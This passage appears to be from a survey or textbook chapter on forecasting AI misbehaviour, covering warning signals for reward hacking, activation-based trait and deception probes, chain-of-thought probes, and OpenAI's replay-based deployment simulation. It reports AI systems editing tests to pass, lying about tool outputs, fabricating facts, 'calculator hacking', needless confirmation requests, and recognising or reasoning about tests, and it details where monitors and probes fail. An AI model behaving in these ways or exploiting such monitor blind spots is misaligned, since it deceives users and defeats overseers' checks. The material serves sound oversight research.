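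At each checkpoint, the model saw a fixed set of programs that pass the tests by cheating. It had to say whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw the program might exploit. Two other language models scored the answers. The warning signal is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4 out of 5.

This share passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% at about step 164. Checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5% but a high score on the questions averaged 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with only 25% for checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores.

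Beigi and colleagues also switched a model that was hacking a flawed scorer to an accurate one. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers to the questions hardly changed. When the flawed scorer returned, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A low hacking rate after the scorer is fixed is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay honest if another loophole appears.

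The researchers chose the threshold of 0.35 using the same runs it describes, so the 40 steps are not yet a tested forecast. The method also needs examples of the cheating in question. EleutherAI, a research group, tried starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards exploits, to track those still too rare to sample reliably. The early estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to a hundred thousand, but their upward trend correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. That test used supervised fine-tuning and mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data, which is much easier than predicting which exploits a model will discover during a single reinforcement learning run.

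## Forecasting from internal activations

Hacking rates and answers to questions about cheating are both measured from text the model writes. An overseer with access to the model's weights can also measure its activations, which takes one pass through the network and no generated text. Researchers hope that activations change before behaviour does, and have tested this across the checkpoints of a training run and within a single response.

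### Drift along a trait direction

To find the direction for a trait, researchers give a model opposite instructions, much as they did to find persona directions during pretraining. For harmlessness, one instruction tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite tells the model to help with anything. Let h̄₊ and h̄₋ be the average activations at one layer under the two kinds of instruction. The trait direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

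d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

To measure checkpoint k of a later training run, the researchers leave out the instructions, run a set of neutral prompts and average the activations to get h̄ₖ. The projection s onto the trait direction, and its drift since the start of the run, are

sₖ = h̄ₖ · d

Δsₖ = sₖ − s₀

Real layers have thousands of activations, but two are enough for an example. Suppose they average (5, 1) under the harmless instructions and (2, 5) under the harmful ones. Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gives (3, −4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, −0.8). If the original model averages (4, 3) on neutral prompts, its projection is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If a later checkpoint averages (3, 4), its projection is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so the model has drifted 1.4 units towards the harmful side. Dividing this by 5, the length of the original model's average, gives −0.28.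 The division allows comparisons between models, whose typical activation sizes vary greatly.

### A monitor for emergent misalignment

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions on each side and paired each instruction with 30 questions, giving 150 activations per side. They extracted the directions once, before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts, such as a request for advice about loneliness, and recorded the drift along all seven directions. They read the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything.

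A *regressor*, a model that predicts a number, converts the seven drifts into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues mainly used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and fitted a separate one for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The calibration data came from 48 LoRA runs on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests. They held out three other datasets for testing: risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

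To measure the true rate of misaligned answers, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous if over 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint is labelled safe if four are misaligned and dangerous if five are, so chance affects the labels near the threshold.

The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous ones and raised 5 false alarms on the 251 safe ones. Simpler measurements did worse:

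| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of drift in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Drift along the main axis of the trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
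| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits mattered. The random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for style, such as verbosity, formality and humour, and 43.9% with seven random directions. The choice of regressor also mattered, and a linear one missed 16.6% using the same seven traits. Nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous, so a much larger share of alarms would be false where dangerous checkpoints are rare.

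The test datasets were new to the monitor but not very different from the calibration data. Risky financial advice resembles harmful medical advice, and part of the misinformation dataset is medical. Nghiem and colleagues also left out each calibration dataset in turn and tested on it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on dangerous checkpoints and the accuracy on safe ones, was only 71.7% in these tests. When calibrated without medical data, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint from the medical runs.

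In another test, the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data and tested the monitors on them. When the remaining data included stories that endorse reckless sports, the monitors missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. Without those stories they missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma this was inevitable, because a random forest's estimate is an average of rates in its calibration data. None of the remaining calibration checkpoints for those two models had a rate above 6%, so no estimate could exceed 6%.

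### How much warning the monitor gives

The regressor estimates the misalignment rate of the current checkpoint, so it is descriptive monitoring. It gives advance warning only if the estimate crosses the threshold before the behaviour does. Nghiem and colleagues report that, in the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavioural change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 training steps and the median was 0, in runs of about 125 steps.

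Three of the early alarms were in Llama runs on financial advice, each 10 steps early, and one was in a Qwen run on the same data, 20 steps early. Three of the late alarms were in Gemma runs on misinformation. An estimator with no forecasting ability would produce roughly this pattern, because random errors near the threshold make some alarms early and others late. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as a screening step that takes little compute, to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

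Even if it is used only for screening, the method takes a lot of work up front. Calibrating it for each model took 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 behavioural tests, which is enough tests to check every checkpoint of 12 further runs directly.

The seven drifts might still help predict later behaviour. Testing this would require fitting the regressor to the misalignment rate 20 or 50 steps after each measurement, then comparing its error with that of a forecast that the rate will not change.

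### Harmless drift and changed conditions

Fine-tuning moves a model's activations even when the data is harmless. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, once with answers that endorse recklessness and once with careful answers. The careful answers produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. Yet the models trained on careful answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on reckless answers.

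The monitor could usually distinguish dangerous checkpoints from the others because their drift was distributed differently across the seven traits. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. It was less reliable on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

An alarm based only on the amount of drift gives many false alarms in long runs. In 626-step runs on ordinary instructions, it flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none was dangerous. For long runs, Nghiem and colleagues built a different alarm that also used the step number and the average drift per step, and they included a long harmless run in its calibration data. Its false positive rate was at most 2.8% on any model, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice.

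They also applied the original random-forest monitor under other changed conditions:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrased instructions for extracting the directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights), calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
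| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, recalibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning of an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the drift levelled off within 10 steps, whereas under LoRA it built up over about 60. The monitor underestimated the misalignment rate in the full fine-tuning runs but still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the true rates from those runs to find that threshold. Paraphrasing the instructions had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 0.984 but almost five times as many misses. An overseer who changes the model or the training method will therefore probably need to recalibrate the monitor, even if it still ranks checkpoints roughly correctly.

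Recalibration did not solve the problem of models that were misaligned from the start. The monitor measures change since the start of the run, so such a model can show little drift while behaving badly throughout. With the threshold for danger raised to 20%, a recalibrated monitor missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones.

### Forecasting an answer from the reasoning before it

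Researchers can check a forecast about behaviour within a single response soon after making it, and they can collect thousands of cases from one model. The model's weights stay fixed during the response, so the forecaster doesn't have to account for further training.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied open reasoning models that had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them on mathematics and science. They gave the models harmful requests and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe, meaning a refusal. The chain of thought can be misleading. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered it.

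The researchers cut each chain of thought short at successive sentences and had the model answer from there, so they knew how it would have responded at each point. Their probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. They compared it with monitors that read the text. The table gives F1 scores for predicting safe answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a model with 7 billion weights and its full chain of thought:

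| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The benchmark's own harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, a small text model fine-tuned for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Guessing at the average rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

The probe, trained on only 100 examples, also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students on a smaller test of 60 cases. Students who had studied those 100 examples did worse than students who had not. Interviews suggested that the students who had studied the examples had picked up irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

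The probe's advantage was less consistent on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe still had the best F1 score, but the ranking was different for the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. On one of the models, a text classifier scored 61.1 on that measure and the probe scored 54.2.

To make forecasts, Chan and colleagues gave the probe only the beginning of the chain of thought. After 20 sentences, it could predict whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Its forecasts were better when it had more reasoning to work from. For answers 50 sentences ahead, F1 was about 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 after five or fewer.

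Chan and colleagues also measured the probe's F1 score at different points in the model's reasoning. It rose roughly in a straight line, from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, so much of the forecast came from the request. They estimate that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

Probes trained on complete chains of thought forecast better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model largely settles early whether it will comply, and that the later reasoning mostly elaborates on that decision. If so, the probe detects a decision already made, and the forecast succeeds because the decision seldom changes. A demanding baseline would stop the reasoning at the sentence where the probe makes its forecast, have the model answer there, and predict that the final answer will be of the same kind.

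### Following a probe through the reasoning

A probe's output can change widely from one token to the next, so a single reading may mislead. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe outputs through the whole chain of thought in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the probes used only one token's activations at a time, the predicted probability of a harmful answer changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens.

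To steady it, they used the running maximum of each number that the probe computes:

zₜ = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ)

If one of these numbers is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, its running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. A final layer turns all the maxima into a probability. This probability can still fall, because some of the numbers count as evidence of harmlessness.

On a standard safety test, probes that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720 for predicting harmful answers. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 0.925, and taking the average gave 0.913. Language models that read the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

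Chrabąszcz and colleagues then calculated features of the whole curve, such as its slope, variability and endpoint, and trained a second classifier on them. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217. Combinations where the original probe was already strong had little room for improvement.

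Probes that did worse than guessing partly inflate this average. On one dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307, and reversing its predictions would have given 0.693. The second classifier scored 0.802, which is 0.495 above the probe's score but only 0.109 above the reversed score. When trained on data from the same source as the test data, it scored 0.933, so the curve contained useful information that the original probe had used incorrectly.

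This method matters most when harmless-looking reasoning precedes a harmful answer, because someone reading the text would miss these cases. They made up 3% to 12% of the samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probes caught only about 40% of them, and following the whole curve of predictions did not significantly improve on using a single one.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried to predict wrong answers in mathematics, which was harder. Features of the curve helped on unfamiliar categories of problem within one dataset, but on the five Llama and Qwen models they didn't help when the training and test problems came from different datasets. Forecasts of harmful answers improved gradually as the reasoning went on, while forecasts of mathematical errors were almost at their best after the first 5% of the reasoning. The researchers think the instability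 behind an error appears almost immediately. The probe may instead mostly detect how hard the problem is, which would let it predict errors without detecting any particular mistake.

### Reward hacking during generation

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while a model is writing its response. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then converted the models' activations into sparse autoencoder features and trained a classifier to tell which version had produced them. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over the tokens of a response and over four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

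Wilhelm and colleagues then tested it on versions of the models that it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was high early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A rule that uses only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen.

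The classifier learned to recognise a kind of fine-tuning, without labels for individual hacks. It could therefore score well by flagging every answer from a heavily affected model, including the honest ones. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 score of 0.95. The results show that the activations contain traces of training on reward hacking, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor can predict which responses will contain a hack.

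In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for "task badness" without training on hacks. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story. They then measured activations along this direction while Qwen3.6-27B worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. The model should report the contradiction, but it often breaks its instructions by editing the tests.

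Over the ten turns before the first such edit, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2%. The two groups diverged about five turns before the edit. Relative to the pace of events, this was a longer warning than the trait monitor gave in most of its runs. The size of the rise distinguished 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77.

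A live monitor would probably do worse than this. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues knew when each model had cheated and measured the rise just before that turn. For runs without cheating, they used the turn when cheating typically occurred. An overseer has to decide at every turn without knowing whether an edit is near. A fixed threshold would also cause many false alarms, because 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which the others cheated.

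The pattern was weaker in Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so it indicated failure in general.

The study also tested whether the state contributes to cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction, scaled to a quarter of the size of the activations, cut the rate to 39%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. Doubling the amount subtracted ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 episodes the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. Even the smaller amount was about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

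### What a successful probe does not show

Most of these results are correlations. A probe can predict an outcome from something that accompanies it, and may stop working when the two no longer occur together. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false statements across many subjects. Pushing the activations along the most general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one subject strengthened it. The best general detector was therefore not the direction that most influenced the answers.

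A probe also inherits any faults in its labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which answers were harmful, and some of the mathematical answers they counted as wrong were only in the wrong format. Lies are even harder to label correctly, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of experimental models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that the models believed their statements were false. Some may simply have learned to repeat a false answer. If so, a probe that finds no lie in them may be right, but the experiment would count its result as an error.

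Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie about beliefs that show in their chains of thought. One of them believes that the user is female and uses feminine grammar when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the chains of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose chains of thought revealed their beliefs.

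Cooney and colleagues also tried to replicate an earlier probe, which had been reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, the figure was 73.2%, which shows how much a result can depend on the threshold. Wong and colleagues, who used probes to penalise reward hacking during training, set their threshold for 5% false positives on the probe's validation data. That rate may not hold in a new environment, as the trait monitor's results under full fine-tuning illustrate.

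Probes often fail on kinds of behaviour that were missing from their training data. Ying and colleagues tested sycophantic lies by asking a model science questions, then asking again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert, compared with above 0.95 on the kinds of data they were trained on. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the activations did contain the information that the more narrowly trained probes missed.

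In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reached a similar conclusion about writing style. Probes trained on a narrow range of styles were fragile, while those trained on varied styles had an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. But more varied data may not produce one probe for every purpose. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUROC by only 0.032 with a single universal deception probe, and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception afterwards. An overseer would have to know the type in advance to get the larger gain, and for a new type there would be no matching probe and no examples to train one.

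## Forecasting from past conversations replayed before release

Once training has finished, the overseer must decide whether to release the model. For that decision the overseer needs a rate, such as how many of every 100,000 answers will contain a lie about what the model has done, so ranking checkpoints or responses by risk is little help.

Ordinary safety tests are poorly suited to estimating such a rate. Testers choose difficult or dangerous prompts, so a model that fails 5% of them might fail only 0.01% of the time in ordinary use. The tests also cover only failures that someone has thought of, and models often recognise that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The company takes real conversations between users and an older model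 and has the new model write the next answer.

### How a replay produces a forecast

Suppose model Y is in public use and model X is due to replace it. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. X then answers that message. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for the resulting set of answers, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered in conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2.

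An automated auditor searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and the researchers add any they find to their list. For each kind they write a *grader*, a set of instructions that a language model follows to decide whether an answer shows the behaviour. They then freeze the graders. If r(X → Y) is the share of replayed answers that a grader flags, and r(X) is the share it will flag once X is in public use, the forecast is simply

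r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

For example, if the grader flags 60 of 300,000 replayed answers, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and score the forecast. They check whether the audit missed any new kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common in line with the forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones. Because the graders are frozen, a change of grader can't be mistaken for a change in the model. But a good score doesn't show that the graders are accurate, because a grader that misses a certain kind of lie will miss it both in the replay and in real use.

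### The test on four GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with the reasoning version of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software.

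The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others concern dishonesty. "Lying about tools" means misreporting or inventing a tool's output, and "fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's chain of thought indicates that it isn't. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

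Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The researchers compared the replay with two baselines. The first, "no change", predicts that the new model's rate will equal the previous model's. The second uses OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, a collection of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted scores on this test into rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic axes, to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. This second baseline exists only for nine categories of harmful content.

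### Forecasting the direction of change

In those nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions across the three releases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. The size of the gap between the two methods therefore depends a lot on this one category, although a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right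 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

The replay also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur after release. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

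These figures are less impressive when compared with the "no change" baseline, which predicts that GPT-5.4 will repeat GPT-5.2's rates. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the baseline, and a median multiplicative error of about 1.5 for both. Both correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model is in use.

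### Why the replay did not beat "no change"

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the replay would be more accurate than "no change" for GPT-5.4. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast p against the K answers that the grader flagged among N real ones:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better. The replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If each category's difference in loss were equally likely to favour either method, the replay's average would be at least this good about two times in three.

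The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 ("no change") | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

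Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2. In nine categories the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so a forecast of no change was nearly right. The replay adds errors because the simulation differs from real use, so it was closer than the no-change forecast in only three of these nine. For example, the real rate of harassment rose slightly, while the replay forecast a fall of a third.

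In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay's forecast was closer than "no change" in eight. But "no change" is by definition off by at least that factor in all 11, and an overseer can't identify these categories before release. The overseer can, however, see where the replay forecasts a large change. In six categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more. The rate then moved in the predicted direction in four of them and in the opposite direction in the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

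Under the scoring rule, the penalty for a given multiplicative error is proportional to the real rate, so common behaviours count far more than rare ones. Three categories largely decided the result. The replay lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but it forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools, which gained it almost as much as it lost on fabricated facts. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. The labels for fabricated facts are also doubtful, since OpenAI has warned that removing identifying details from conversations may cause false positives in that category. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the test doesn't show that the replay is worse than "no change" either.

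Two mistakes in the registered analysis show how fragile such comparisons are. Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look worse than it was. With that error, p was 0.20. They also corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompts baseline, which made the baseline stronger. The replay then beat it in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

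### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so an overseer using this method could have known about it before release. Because the new model writes the answers in a replay, the replay can reveal behaviours that are absent from the old conversations.

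This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it is a single case and calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, which made it relatively easy to find. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, and their audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the conclusion depends on the auditor always noticing a behaviour that occurs ten times, which one successful case can't establish.

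The study's worst rate forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An overseer who trusted the forecast would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it became 3.2 times as common, so predicting no change would have been more accurate.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This splits the total error into two ratios:

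r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio on the right is the *environment error*. It compares GPT-5.4 in real use with GPT-5.4 in a replay of the same kind of conversation, so a difference comes from the technical set-up, such as a tool that works differently. The second ratio is the error from the conversation sample. It compares the same model in the same set-up on conversations from different sources. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast will be right by luck if the set-up halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

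The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. This explanation is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool, and it is better news for the method than if users' conversations had changed drastically between releases.

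The choice of conversations still matters, because in a typical category the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. They caution that OpenAI changed its models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

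An overseer can measure the environment error before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, describes this check. GPT-5.5's replayed and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. To forecast how much a rate will change, OpenAI compares replays by the new and old models, as Williams and colleagues did to forecast the direction of change. If the simulation halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison fails when the simulation affects the two models differently, as it might if only one tends to misuse a faulty tool.

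OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, with the rate rising from 0.05% to 0.07%, and would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI found no calculator hacking. It treated changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance. It could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since altered the simulation too much. Improving the method between releases therefore means that the overseer loses part of the record that would show how far to trust it.

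### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether replays are harder to recognise as tests than ordinary tests are. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model in real use, in replays of its own conversations, and in several ordinary tests, and judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other monitors searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored.

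| Share of transcripts | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming in the chain of thought | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

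The 26.8% figure for one group of alignment tests comes almost entirely from a single scenario, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. Transcripts from that scenario made up well over half of the group, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of them. In several other scenarios, it never mentioned being tested. The metagaming figures also depend on an automated monitor. When OpenAI researchers checked flagged answers by hand in another sample of ChatGPT conversations, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of all answers.

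Even with these reservations, the difference between replays and ordinary tests is very large. However, this case favoured the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and a mismatch in style could reveal that it is a replay.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat usually requires only the text. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read and change files or contact other services, and those files and services have changed by the time of the replay. Recreating them exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the overseer wants to forecast.

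Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It had four sources of information:

- the original task record, so that an identical command can get an identical response, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it can run commands safely
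- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The simulator was tested on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown the beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four sources, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

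One judge could no longer tell simulated endings from real ones, but a better judge might. After OpenAI switched to GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings passed as real in 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A realistic ending may also be an inaccurate forecast. A more direct check is to have GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks and compare the rates of misbehaviour in the replays and the originals. OpenAI reports that the difference was just about within the margin of error.

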